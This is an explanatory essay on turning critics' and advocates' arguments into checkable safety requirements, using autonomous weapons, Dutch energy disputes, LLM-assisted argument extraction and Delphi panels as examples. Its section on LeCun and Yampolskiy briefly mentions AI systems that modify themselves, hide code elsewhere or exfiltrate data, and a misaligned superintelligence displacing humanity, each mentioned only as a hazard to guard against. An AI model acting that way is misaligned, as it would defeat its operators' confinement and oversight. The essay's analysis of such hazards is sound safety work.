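# Deriving AI safety requirements from a technology's critics and advocates

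## What a safety requirement is and why both camps are asked

A safety requirement specifies what a system, or the people who build and run it, must or must not do to keep a risk acceptable. For example, a lift must not move while its doors are open, and a factory must test its fire alarms every month. A requirement is worded so that someone can check whether it has been met. Engineers normally get requirements from the people who order and use a system. This works well enough for lifts, but less well for technologies that many people would rather not have at all, such as weapons that pick their own targets or frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

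An analyst can derive safety requirements from the dispute over a technology by turning both opponents' and promoters' arguments into checkable statements and combining them. There is no single established method for this, but there are related practices in several fields, including requirements engineering, forecasting, psychology, security testing and technology assessment (the study of a technology's likely effects on society, usually for policymakers). These practices were developed for different purposes. It is an open question whether combining the two camps' arguments gives a fuller set of requirements or a weaker one.

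### From complaint to requirement

The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018) defines a requirement as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions". A condition here is a measurable circumstance or event under which the requirement applies. Most of what people say in public arguments does not specify such conditions.

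Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. An opponent might complain, "These weapons will kill civilians." That forecast may well be right, but an engineer cannot build to it and an inspector cannot test against it. The complaint can be restated as a goal, "The weapon must not kill civilians." Almost anyone could agree to that goal, because it does not specify how to tell, before a war, whether a given weapon complies.

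The next step is to ask how the deaths would happen. The answer is a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm and that a safety requirement should prevent or limit. One hazard here is that people walk into the target area after the operator last looked at it, while the weapon is still searching. A third version of the requirement addresses this hazard: "The weapon must break off its attack if its operator has not seen live images of the target area in the last ten minutes." The ten-minute figure is only an illustration, and a real one would need trials. But a tester could now stage the situation, read the log and decide whether the weapon met the requirement.

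The requirement covers only one of the ways a civilian could die, while the complaint covered all of them. A sensor that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is another hazard and needs its own requirement. An opponent may also object that the rewrite concedes too much, since it assumes that somebody will field the weapon. That objection is fair, but the definition of a requirement also allows a ban, such as "No unit may field a weapon that selects human beings as targets", which is fairly easy to check.

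The last rewrite is harder for AI software than for most machines. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 43 studies, notes that AI systems usually lack precise requirements. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 126 studies, lists specifying requirements among the most common difficulties. Requirements are hard to specify because an AI model learns its behaviour from training data, whereas developers of conventional software translate a written requirement into code. In an AI model, there may be no line of code that corresponds to the sentence in the specification. Neither survey covers the current generation of models (the later one stops at July 2023), but those models also learn from data.

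Judging a whole list requires two more terms. Completeness is the share of the relevant hazards that a set of requirements covers. Nobody knows all the relevant hazards, so in practice completeness is an estimate. Dilution is the loss of force when negotiators drop a requirement, make it vaguer, make it optional or give it exceptions in order to win agreement. Negotiators would dilute the ten-minute rule if they changed it to "The weapon should, where operationally feasible, break off its attack if its operator has not seen recent images of the target area." The list would still cover the hazard, so its completeness and number of entries would stay the same, but a manufacturer could ignore the rule without breaking it.

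### What each side tends to miss

The usual procedures for collecting requirements favour the people who want the system. ISO/IEC/IEEE define requirements elicitation as identifying and documenting the needs of customers and end users. *System Requirement (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, describes system requirements as written "from the supplier's perspective". The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of a stakeholder is wider and covers anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in the system. Its examples include supporters, trainers, regulators and the people who dispose of the system, but not opponents or bystanders. The definition doesn't exclude them, and a villager under the flight path of an armed drone plainly has an interest in it, but a project team that uses the examples as a checklist will miss that villager.

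A camp is a group of people who share an overall stance on a technology. Critics want the technology stopped or tightly limited, and advocates want it developed and used. The same group can be a critic of one technology and an advocate of another. Greenpeace is a critic in most disputes over technology, but it was an advocate for an environmentally friendlier refrigerator that it once worked with scientists and a manufacturer to bring to market.

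*Technology Assessment in a Dialectic Key* (Majone, 1977) explains why advocates might overlook hazards in a technology they know better than anyone. Technical knowledge is a body of rules for making a thing work under stated conditions. These rules explain success but not failures such as a bridge collapse, so commissions of inquiry always draw on a wider range of expertise than specialists in the failed technology have. Innovators also begin by assuming that their invention will do what they claim and have no bad effects worth mentioning. Their colleagues are poorly placed to correct them, since specialists in a field tend to share the same unspoken assumptions. Majone adds that on a very large project, the manufacturer may employ nearly all the relevant experts, leaving few outsiders to review it.

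The nuclear industry was unusually conscious of risk. Its engineers wrote out how a catastrophe might unfold and devised a countermeasure for each step. A candle flame still set fire to the control cables at the Browns Ferry reactor, which Majone takes as proof that nobody can foresee every way of failing. Majone also attributes the industry's caution largely to public pressure. Where nuclear power developed without criticism, it had few of the safety features that were by then standard in the United States, such as containment shells around pressurised-water reactors. Majone makes this comparison in a single sentence and names no country, and differences in wealth or regulation might explain part of it. If the comparison holds, it is the kind of evidence the approach needs, because it identifies specific safety hardware that insiders mostly did without when left to themselves.

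The matching argument about opponents is based more on their position than on documented cases. They seldom have access to the system, its manuals or its test results, so they tend to know little about the conditions it operates in. The ten-minute rule, for example, creates a new hazard, because a weapon that breaks off is still airborne, armed and short of fuel. Anyone who had handled such a weapon would ask at once what it does next. Opponents also rarely pay for the precautions they call for, so they have little reason to work out the price.

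The harm of not using a technology is even harder for opponents to see, because it often falls on people who will never connect it with the decision. Majone reports that some knowledgeable critics of health policy thought comparatively little medical care was effective and wanted to defer further development of therapies. If one of the deferred therapies works, the delay harms patients, most of whom will not know it.

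A Dutch plan to store carbon dioxide shows the same split between those who bear the risk and those who would gain. Pesch, Correljé and colleagues (2016), in *Energy justice and controversies*, describe how Shell proposed to inject the gas from its refinery near Rotterdam into empty gas fields under the town of Barendrecht. The project was expected to lower national emissions, but the risk was local. Residents worried about their safety, the value of their houses and having no say. In November 2010 the government cancelled the project for lack of support, and a few months later it gave up on all storage under Dutch land. The residents' worries were reasonable, but people who live above a gas field have no particular reason to count the emissions that storage would have prevented.

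### Controversy as informal technology assessment

Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, argued in 1986 that public controversies function as informal technology assessment. If each side misses what the other sees, a public dispute might uncover some of what a formal study would. Promoters have a motive to find errors in their critics' warnings, and critics have a motive to find hazards that the promoters' safety report left out. Neither side needs a commissioning body to pay them to look or tell them where.

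Pesch and colleagues built on this idea in their study of the Dutch disputes. They distinguish a formal track of assessment, which consists of permits, legal procedures and impact studies, from an informal one that runs through protest groups and the media. When the formal track leaves out something people care about, the concern "overflows" into the informal track, and sometimes it flows back and changes the rules. In Barendrecht, officials had defined the issue as technical risk and told residents that the project was completely safe, which did not answer the questions about house prices and who had the right to decide. *Ethics and impact assessments of large energy projects* similarly argues that each formal method tends to protect a single value. Environmental impact assessment protects sustainability, cost-benefit analysis protects utility, and risk assessment protects safety.

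The second dispute in the study concerned exploratory drilling for shale gas near the town of Boxtel. Dutch law required no environmental impact assessment for exploration, and at first nobody local protested. Then reports of environmental and health risks came from the United States. Residents and a large bank with a data storage facility near the drilling site went to court. In 2011 the judges found that the municipality had not followed the right procedure, and a moratorium followed.

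The controversies also contributed to a revision of the national Mining Act, which took effect in January 2017. Mining companies must now identify all safety risks for residents and the environment and indicate how they can reduce them. Pesch and colleagues report that permits issued under the new approach carried substantially more requirements, including production limits and tremor monitoring. This is about the closest example in the record of complaints becoming checkable requirements. The protesters deserve only part of the credit, because earthquakes near the Groningen gas field in 2012 had caused widespread damage to buildings, which did much to discredit the old law.

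An obvious weakness of Rip's mechanism is that people with a motive to find hazards also have a motive to exaggerate or downplay them. Controversy therefore helps identify possible hazards but is a poor way to judge how much each one matters. It also needs a specific subject. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) consulted experts in Britain, France, Germany and Canada about the AI disputes of 2012 to 2022. They found that earlier disputes arose from particular applications, such as image recognition or recommendation algorithms in a particular setting, and tended to involve organised groups with a demonstrable stake. By contrast, disputes over generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, touched on many topics superficially and addressed the public at large.

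The older kind of complaint is much easier to turn into requirements. A complaint about facial recognition in a school involves a specific place, operator and way of going wrong. A workshop of the research project Shaping AI listed the structural problems that the same decade of disputes had exposed in general-purpose AI, including lack of transparency, misinformation, biased output and the taking of data without consent. These are broad categories, and someone writing requirements would still have to do most of the work of finding the hazards that belong in them.

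### A fuller list or a weaker one

This leads to two conflicting expectations. The hopeful one is that opposed camps see different hazards, so a joint list will be more complete than either camp's own. For example, if the critics' requirements cover six of ten relevant hazards and the advocates' cover five, with three in common, the joint list covers eight. The gain shrinks as the overlap grows, and there would be none if both camps had named the same five hazards.

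A sceptic would look at the same numbers and expect the requirements to weaken once both camps have to accept them. Advocates will resist whatever is expensive or slows the work down. Critics have a less obvious reason to resist, which is that a rule for using a weapon safely implies that using it can be acceptable. If each camp strikes out whatever only the other proposed, the list falls from eight hazards to three, and those three may survive in diluted wording. In the extreme case, the two sides agree only on record-keeping, staff training and a sentence about the importance of safety, because these don't require either side to give anything up.

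Both expectations can be true, since the first concerns what goes into the list and the second concerns what comes out of the negotiation. The Dutch cases support the first but hardly test the second. In Boxtel, the drilling company and the protesters didn't have to sign the same document, because judges and ministers made the changes and could adopt a demand that the industry disliked.

### The order of work

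The practices form a sequence of six steps. First, the analyst chooses sources, deciding whose words will stand for each camp. A bad choice can undo all the later work. At Colmar in France, researchers and local people designed a field trial of genetically modified vines together, and in 2010 other critics of such crops destroyed it. Second, the analyst extracts draft requirements by rewriting the complaints and promises in what each camp has written or said, as shown for the weapon. Third, because texts leave gaps, the analyst questions the people themselves, for example through a Delphi study, which surveys anonymous experts in several rounds.

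Then the analyst has the camps critique each other's drafts, either as partners in an adversarial collaboration or as attackers and defenders in a red-team–blue-team exercise. Next, the analyst combines the drafts, using a rule for what stays on the list when the camps disagree. That rule largely determines which of the two expectations comes true. Finally, the analyst checks the combined list against hazards that neither camp supplied, such as those in accident records, and compares its wording with the first drafts line by line to find added qualifiers such as "where feasible".

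## Extracting requirements from what each camp has written or said

Critics and advocates of a disputed technology have usually already explained their reasons in books, open letters, company documents, interviews and comments to regulators, so an analyst can work without their cooperation. The analyst chooses sources for each camp, identifies their conclusions and lists the premises those conclusions rely on. The analyst then sorts the premises by type and rewrites them as draft requirements. Language models can now do most of the reading, and studies from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how reliable they are.

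### Choosing the texts

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what a national plan for AI should contain and received 10,068 submissions. Two teams used language models to sort them, and both teams left out many of the critics.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wanted policy ideas, so its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) concentrates on 721 submissions from organisations, which yielded 4,784 recommendations. Individuals sent about 93% of all submissions. Most of theirs were very short, thin on substance and negative in tone, and around 95% concerned copyright. Setting them aside made sense for IFP's purpose but would be a mistake when looking for requirements. Thousands of people repeating one complaint still point to a hazard (a company trains a model on an artist's work without permission), and an analyst only has to turn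 it into a requirement once.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a model to label the same submissions by worldview. The model discarded 485 for lack of usable policy input, including one that dismissed AI as a scam with no place in America's future. The researchers stress that they passed no judgement on such views. But a flat rejection is among the easiest statements to convert into a requirement, since it amounts to a call for a ban. The paper's "civil society" category also puts trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo alongside nonprofits and private individuals, so using it as the critics' camp would bring in a good deal of industry opinion. It is safer to sort sources by their stance on the technology than by the kind of body they come from.

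Leaving out one kind of source can make the requirements miss a whole class of hazards. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on United States federal regulations, used a language model to extract 13.6 million separate claims, and sorted claims by main concern. Safety was the main concern in 39% of labour unions' claims, but in only 2% of industry's and under 1% of law firms'. Industry wrote mostly about costs, and law firms about legal authority. These comments cover every kind of regulation, so the proportions may differ in a dispute over weapons or AI. Still, a critics' camp made up of lawyers and campaigners would probably say little about accidents at work.

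The choice of texts also tends to favor well-known authors, because they are the easiest to find and publish the most. One remedy is to decide which roles each camp should include before choosing authors. These might be a designer, an operator, a lawyer and somebody who would live with the consequences. The analyst can also cap the number of texts from any one author, and stop when several new texts in a row add no new hazard.

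### Conclusions and the premises beneath them

The hazards appear in an argument's premises. Its conclusion, such as "nobody should use autonomous weapons", is usually a verdict on the whole technology, which is hard to turn into any requirement other than an outright ban.

Suppose a critic writes, "These weapons cannot tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle, so nobody should use them." The conclusion depends on another premise that the critic left out, and at least two would fit. One is that nobody should use a weapon that ever makes this mistake, which would rule out every weapon anyone is likely to build. Another is that nobody should use a weapon that makes this mistake more often than human soldiers do, which sets an error rate that a better sensor might one day meet.

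Logicians call an argument with a missing part an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter (2026) automated the task of filling in that part in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*. A language model proposes the missing premise, other software translates the whole argument into logical formulas, and a solver tests whether the conclusion now follows. The test catches a premise that fails to complete the argument, but when two premises would each complete it, the test cannot show which one was intended. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) therefore treats the logical test as a mechanical check of completeness. It uses argument schemes, which are stock patterns of reasoning, to limit what an annotator may fill in. Where a scheme still allows two readings, the analyst should record both and mark them as inferred.

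Analysts also add requirements of their own. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) warns that people who read interview transcripts may miss requirements or introduce some that nobody mentioned, and describes a way to tie every extracted goal to the phrase it came from. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, did something similar with twelve interviews at the cybersecurity company eSentire. At the best of four settings, their model found every requirement the interviewees had stated, but 27% of its list matched nothing they had asked for. At the worst setting, the figure was 59%. Keeping the links is useful in practice because a person can check each entry against its source and remove such extras fairly quickly.

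The model also inferred needs that nobody had voiced, and two experts at the company rated 75% of these, on average, as useful, meaning that they saved time for people who wanted the software. But an opponent of a weapon might find an inferred requirement sensible and still object to having it attributed to them.

### A conversion rule for each type of premise

Regulators often turn arguments into requirements. Spangher and colleagues traced public comments to individual provisions of federal rules, meaning sentences that tell somebody what to do. Agencies had taken up the wording of 26% of the comments matched to provisions they added, and about 11% of those matched to provisions they modified. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of these matches. The percentages exclude comments that led to no change, and shared wording doesn't prove that a comment caused the change. Still, they show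 that complaints and suggestions can supply the text of a binding rule.

Converting premises into requirements more systematically requires a way to sort them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) distinguish five types of premise: causal, forecast, evaluative, definitional and factual. They use these types to diagnose disputes but do not derive requirements from them. The table below adds a conversion rule for each type, and one for the benefits that advocates promise. The examples concern an autonomous weapon, and their figures are illustrative.

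| Premise | What it becomes | Example of a premise | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: one thing leads to another | A safeguard that breaks the link | Jamming leaves the weapon acting on old information. | The weapon must break off within 30 seconds of losing its radio link. |
| Forecast: something will happen | A monitoring duty with a trigger | Armed groups will get hold of these weapons. | The exporter must account for every unit each year and stop sales to any buyer who has lost one. |
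| Evaluative: something is good or bad | A limit | It is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill. | The weapon must not select a human being as a target. |
| Definitional: something counts as something else | A scope clause | A munition that circles until it finds a target is an autonomous weapon. | These requirements apply to every munition that searches for its own target. |
| Factual: something is the case | A recorded assumption and a date for checking it | The sensor confuses buses with troop carriers. | The maker must repeat the recognition test for every software version. |
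| Promised benefit | A performance level to demonstrate | The weapon will spare more civilians than soldiers do. | In trials, the weapon must hit fewer civilian targets than trained soldiers facing the same scenes. |

Causal claims are the most useful for deriving requirements because they describe how the harm would happen and therefore where to interrupt it. Someone who doubts the mechanism may still accept a safeguard that is easy to implement.

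Nobody can check a forecast until its outcome is known, which may take years. A trigger lets people who expect different futures agree now on what to do in each. It has to name a quantity to measure, a threshold and an action, because without the action the requirement only obliges somebody to monitor the quantity.

Values need to be handled differently. A person who thinks it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill will not change their mind because the machine is accurate, so a limit based on that view should have no exception for good performance. Definitions matter too, because a narrow scope clause can weaken a whole list of requirements without changing any other line. If the clause covered only weapons that "understand" their orders, the requirements would apply to no existing weapon.

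Under the rule for promised benefits, whoever promises a benefit must prove it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for instance, has argued that autonomous weapons could one day follow the laws of war better than human soldiers. An advocate who believes this gives up little by agreeing to demonstrate it before anyone fields the weapon.

The types can be hard to tell apart. "Automation will throw drivers out of work" is both a forecast and a causal claim. Koçak and colleagues used two models to find conflicts between pairs of arguments about existential risk. When both models found the same conflict, they gave it the same type about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, the conversion rules would produce different requirements, so the analyst should try both types.

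### What 493 podcast episodes show about AI risk

Koçak and colleagues studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews often run for two or three hours. They covered episode 1 (April 2018) through episode 493 (March 2026), except for two episodes that were unavailable. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. Guests ramble and phrase things loosely, but speech has an advantage over writing here because an interviewer can ask what they mean.

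For each guest, language models first summarised everything the guest had said about the risks and effects of AI. DeepSeek and Claude then separately listed the summary's conclusions, premises and the links between them. GPT-4.1 compared the two lists with the source and settled the final version. The process yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and the typical argument had about five premises.

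As a check, two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from thirty of the summaries, then reviewed what the models had extracted from the same thirty. They accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models extracted arguments accurately from the summaries. But the students worked from machine-written summaries, not transcripts, so they could not have noticed anything a summary had left out or distorted.

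An earlier version of the output, which the students reviewed, contained only 109 chains from the same thirty summaries. The number of arguments found therefore depends on the tool as well as the text. If one camp's list of draft requirements is longer than the other's, that alone is weak evidence that the camp sees more hazards.

The arguments for 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Koçak and colleagues inferred these premises by assuming that speakers mean to be coherent. Speakers left 42.5% of evaluative premises and 39.7% of definitional ones unstated, compared with 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts. When premises are converted into requirements, values become limits and definitions become scope clauses, so the requirements that constrain a technology most firmly depend most on an analyst's guess about what the speaker meant.

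Next, the models compared optimists' arguments with pessimists'. Of the 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk (the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), the models classified 82% as having incompatible conclusions. They then searched each of these pairs for conflicting premises and marked some of the conflicts as roots, meaning disagreements that would remain even if the speakers settled all their others.

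| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The middle column is the base rate. Speakers on this podcast state many facts, so some factual clashes would occur even if disagreements were spread across premises at random. The 19.0% rate of factual disagreement is only half of what chance would produce. Forecasts make up about a tenth of the premises but a quarter of the roots.

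For example, the arguments of the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, contain 23 premises, of which 12 are factual. If their root disagreements fell on premises at random, about 52% would be factual, but only one of the three is. Koçak and colleagues made this comparison for every pair and averaged the results. Each conclusion appears in dozens of pairs, so they estimated the uncertainty by resampling conclusions instead of pairs. The differences from chance held up for every type except definitions.

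If these figures are right, about two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk would convert into safeguards and monitoring duties. That is encouraging for a joint list, because people can often agree to install a safeguard or watch for a trigger even if they disagree about whether it will ever matter. It is much harder to agree on a limit that one side considers pointless.

The prominence of forecasts should be treated with caution because it depends on counting them separately from facts. An earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree* lists only four types of premise, with no separate type for forecasts. Together, facts and forecasts account for 44.7% of the roots of disagreement, slightly less than the 49.3% expected by chance. The separation is still worth keeping when writing requirements, since an engineer can test a present fact but not a prediction.

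The student reviewers checked only the extraction. The evidence for the later steps is that the models mostly agreed with each other. The two worker models had both found about 74% of the conflicts on the final list for existential risk. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that silence about values might look like agreement. They respond that their method recovers unstated values, and that a Forecasting Research Institute study in which opposing experts talked for months also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and causal models.

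The mix of roots differs in other disputes. In the debate over employment, 47.8% are forecasts. In the paper's third debate, over what it calls "S-risk", 29.6% are evaluative premises. The paper uses "S-risk" to mean risk to human social relationships, for example from AI companions, whereas other writing about AI usually uses it to mean a risk of suffering on a vast scale. Requirements for AI companions would probably need more limits and be harder to agree on.

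Using a single podcast also shapes the results. The models assigned 209 conclusions to existential risk, 57 to surveillance and privacy, 50 to bias and discrimination and 18 to energy and environmental costs. These numbers reflect the host's choice of guests and questions. An analyst who ranked hazards by how often guests mentioned them would write many requirements about losing control of AI and few about unfair decisions on loans or jobs.

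Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments on existential risk by mechanism, meaning the causal story behind the conclusion, into 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic mechanisms. Fourteen arguments rest on a misaligned superintelligence that pushes humanity aside, and only one rests on the conversion of robots into weapons. Each mechanism should yield at least one draft requirement, however few people mentioned it, because the number of mentions measures popularity, not danger.

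### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that developers can manage them by building gradually and adding countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The requirements below come from applying the conversion rules to premises in both arguments. They do not appear in the paper, neither speaker has proposed or endorsed them, and their figures are placeholders.

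From LeCun's premises:

- Superintelligence will arrive gradually (forecast). "The developer must run the same capability tests on every new version. If any score rises by more than 20% from one version to the next, the developer must hold the release until it has repeated all safety tests."
- Gradual progress lets developers add guardrails step by step (causal). "A developer must not start training a more capable model until the safeguards on its current model have passed an outside test."
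- People's own AI assistants will block manipulation by other AI systems (promised benefit). "Before a company presents an assistant as protection against manipulation, the assistant must stop 95 of 100 attempts written by the most capable model on sale."
- A language model gives no real help with biological weapons beyond what search engines and libraries offer (factual). "Before each release, the developer must show that volunteers with the model do no better on a harmless stand-in task than volunteers with a search engine and a library."

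From Yampolskiy's premises:

- A system that modifies itself can hide parts of its code elsewhere (causal). "The operator must confine the system to a listed set of machines and must show every three months that a hired team could not get data out."
- AI systems will come to modify themselves (forecast). "The developer must log every change that a system makes to its own code and must shut the system down if a change takes effect without human approval."
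- With existential risks there is no second chance (factual). "A developer must not count repair after the event as a safeguard against any failure that could kill more than a million people."
- Controlling superintelligence means keeping it safe permanently, like a machine that never stops (definitional). "In these requirements, a system is under control only if its operator can show that it will stay safe for as long as any copy of it exists."

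The requirements derived from LeCun's argument are strict. His optimistic forecast of gradual progress, taken literally, produces a rule that can stop a release. If he is right, the rule will never be triggered and will place almost no burden on developers. Another of his premises is that developers can build explicit guardrails such as "obey humans" into AI systems designed around objectives, but not into language models. An analyst could reasonably turn that into a rule against using language models wherever obedience matters.

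LeCun's list includes manipulation and biological weapons because he was rebutting warnings about them. Yampolskiy's more abstract argument mentions neither. An advocate's rebuttals are therefore a good place to look for hazards, especially ones that the chosen critics don't mention. The combined list covers more hazards than either half, although another analyst might have picked premises that overlap more.

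The rules for monitoring capability jumps and self-modification are compatible, and both camps could adopt them without settling their argument about the pace of progress. Recoverability is a bigger obstacle, and two of the pair's three root disagreements concern it. LeCun expects good AI systems to defeat rogue ones and countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy's rule against relying on later repair would stop a developer from counting on either. The definition in the scope clause goes further and would turn the whole list into a ban, because no developer could show that a system will stay safe forever.

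The models listed no value judgments, stated or unstated, among the premises of either argument. Koçak and colleagues note in their own commentary that both speakers treat human extinction as unacceptable, and the rule about a million deaths depends on that value. An analyst who derived requirements only from the extracted premises would have had no basis for that rule, and could also have missed a difference in values.

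LeCun does not say how large a jump in capability would count as sudden, and Yampolskiy does not say how many deaths make a failure irreversible. The analyst has to get these thresholds from trials or from people willing to commit to a figure.

### What the texts leave open

An analyst who works only from texts can't ask follow-up questions. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) argues that requirements have to come out of dialogue, because people forget things, feel social pressure and struggle to put their needs into words. The analyst could settle whether the scope clause is fair by asking Yampolskiy if ten years of demonstrated control would be enough for a limited use. If he says yes, the clause needs rewriting. If he says no, the requirement is a ban, and the analyst should state it openly rather than hide it in a definition.

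Most of these texts also exist to persuade. Koçak and colleagues point out that they analyse the reasoning people express, which may differ from the reasoning that formed their opinions. Omissions are a bigger problem for requirements than exaggeration, which leads to a performance level the product fails to reach if a promise is exaggerated, or to some extra testing if a danger is. IFP found that leading AI developers' submissions tended to focus on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and to avoid topics such as civil rights and evidence of risks. These companies probably know more than anyone about how their systems fail, but they are unlikely to include that knowledge in documents written to win support.

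Using a model to read the sources introduces another kind of selection. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a rule about which foods shops must stock to accept government food benefits. On a human-labelled sample, all four were right more than 90% of the time about whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But when the models could name any theme as a comment's main argument, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments, rising to 30% when they chose from a fixed list of 17 themes. Najera and colleagues suggest keeping every model's reading, labelled with the model's name, whereas Koçak and colleagues let a third model make the final choice. Keeping every reading seems better for a first draft of requirements, because an editor can easily delete a duplicate but cannot restore a hazard that a model dropped.

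*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that every model tested represented minority views less well than other views when summarising 1,000 opinions on a public question. Koçak and colleagues avoid this problem at the start by summarising one speaker at a time, but it could still affect any step that merges many people's arguments into a short list.

When critics have left few texts, it is usually possible to ask a critic for the missing arguments rather than have a model write them. A model that rarely objects is a poor source of critics' requirements. Spangher and colleagues tried something similar by asking models to comment on proposed federal rules. About 5% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of the claims in real comments. Four of the five models agreed least with labour unions, the group that raises safety most often.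 Instructing the models to write as a particular kind of commenter did little to close the gap. The newest of those models, GPT-5, is more than a year old, and later ones may do better.

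## Delphi studies: anonymous rounds of expert judgement

In a Delphi study, organisers put the same questions to a panel of experts, show everyone the anonymous answers and reasons, and then let each expert answer again. This fills some of the gaps in written arguments because panellists can commit to a threshold, such as how long an autonomous weapon may keep searching without fresh images, and respond to the other camp's reasons without facing anyone in a meeting. The results depend heavily on who sits on the panel and how the organisers define agreement.

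### How the rounds work

The method comes from RAND, an American research institute. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) recounts that in 1953 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds with controlled feedback to RAND's earlier ways of pooling opinions. In meetings, whoever talks most tends to sway the group, much of the talk has little to do with the problem, and people hesitate to contradict a majority. A Delphi study replaces the meeting with anonymous questionnaires. The organisers control what passes between the experts and take the group's view from a statistic, usually the median (the middle answer), so nobody has to sign a joint statement.

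Suppose seven experts must say how many minutes an autonomous weapon may keep searching after its operator last saw live images. In the first round they answer 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 60, and each gives a reason. The organisers send the panel these reasons, along with the median (10 minutes) and the lower and upper quartiles (2 and 15), which bound roughly the middle half of the answers. The expert who answered 1 points out that a bus can drive into the target area in under a minute. The expert who answered 60 has in mind a weapon that hunts warships on the open sea, where road traffic is not a risk. In the second round the panel may settle on a figure near 10, but it would do better to write two requirements, one for land and one for sea.

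Organisers also need a rule for when to stop. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) gives the usual options: stop at consensus, stop when the answers no longer change, or fix the number of rounds in advance. Two or three rounds are typical. Some organisers close questions one at a time. In *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), which concerns robots that remove blood clots, the organisers dropped each question that reached 80% agreement and sent the rest back with the current percentage. When critics and advocates disagree, it makes sense to stop once both sides have given the same answers twice, even if those answers are far apart, because a third round will probably just tire them.

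### The same ratings can pass or fail

Suppose twenty experts rate the ten-minute rule from 1 (reject) to 5 (essential). Two give it a 1, three a 3, eleven a 4 and four a 5. The median is 4. Whether the panel has reached consensus depends on how the study defines consensus.

| Definition of consensus | What the ratings give | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% rate it 4 or 5 | 15 of 20, or 75% | Pass |
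| At least 80% rate it 4 or 5 | 15 of 20, or 75% | Fail |
| Interquartile range at most 1, standard deviation at most 1.5 | 0.5 and about 1.1 | Pass |
| At least 90% within one point of the median, over 50% on it | 90% and 55% | Pass |
| At least 90% within one point of the median, over 60% on it | 90% and 55% | Fail |

The interquartile range is the gap between the two quartiles, and the standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their average. All five definitions are reasonable. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a Delphi study on how researchers should report statistics about publications, uses 80% and notes that 75% is the common figure. If one expert moved from 3 to 4, the ten-minute rule would also pass at 80%. Organisers should publish the threshold before the first round, because picking it after seeing the ratings would largely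 let them pick the result.

None of these definitions depends on which camp a rating came from. If the panel had eighteen advocates and two critics, the two ratings of 1 could be the critics', and the rule could pass even though both critics rejected it. With ten of each, the same twenty ratings would mean that at least five critics supported the rule, which is far better evidence that both camps can accept it. Organisers can address this by computing the percentages separately for each camp.

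Medians can also mislead when a panel splits. If ten experts rated a requirement 1 and ten rated it 5, the median would be 3, a rating that nobody chose. This split would correctly fail to count as consensus under every definition in the table, but a reader who saw only the median might think the panel was indifferent.

### Looking for agreement or for opposition

In 1970 the American researcher Murray Turoff published a variant, the policy Delphi, for questions that have no single correct answer. The organisers choose people who are likely to disagree and use the rounds to bring out their positions and assumptions. Hsu and Sandford, in *The Delphi Technique*, describe the policy Delphi's purpose as producing the strongest possible opposing viewpoints for policymakers to consider.

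Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a two-round policy Delphi on European AI rules in mid-2024. They invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one round. The panel rated many statements separately for likelihood and desirability. For instance, 86% thought it desirable to have robust global treaties or international bodies for AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Separate ratings are also useful for requirements, because on a single scale of support, an expert who thinks a safeguard is undesirable might give the same low score as one who would welcome it but doubts that anyone will adopt it.

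The panel agreed more than Ojanen and colleagues had expected. For example, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Only one of the nineteen panellists in that round came from industry, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the mix may have favoured formal regulation. A policy Delphi can bring out opposing views only if the organisers recruit people who hold them. Ojanen and colleagues also let new members join in the second round and did not show them the first round's full results, so the study records many positions but provides little information about how people respond to each other's reasons.

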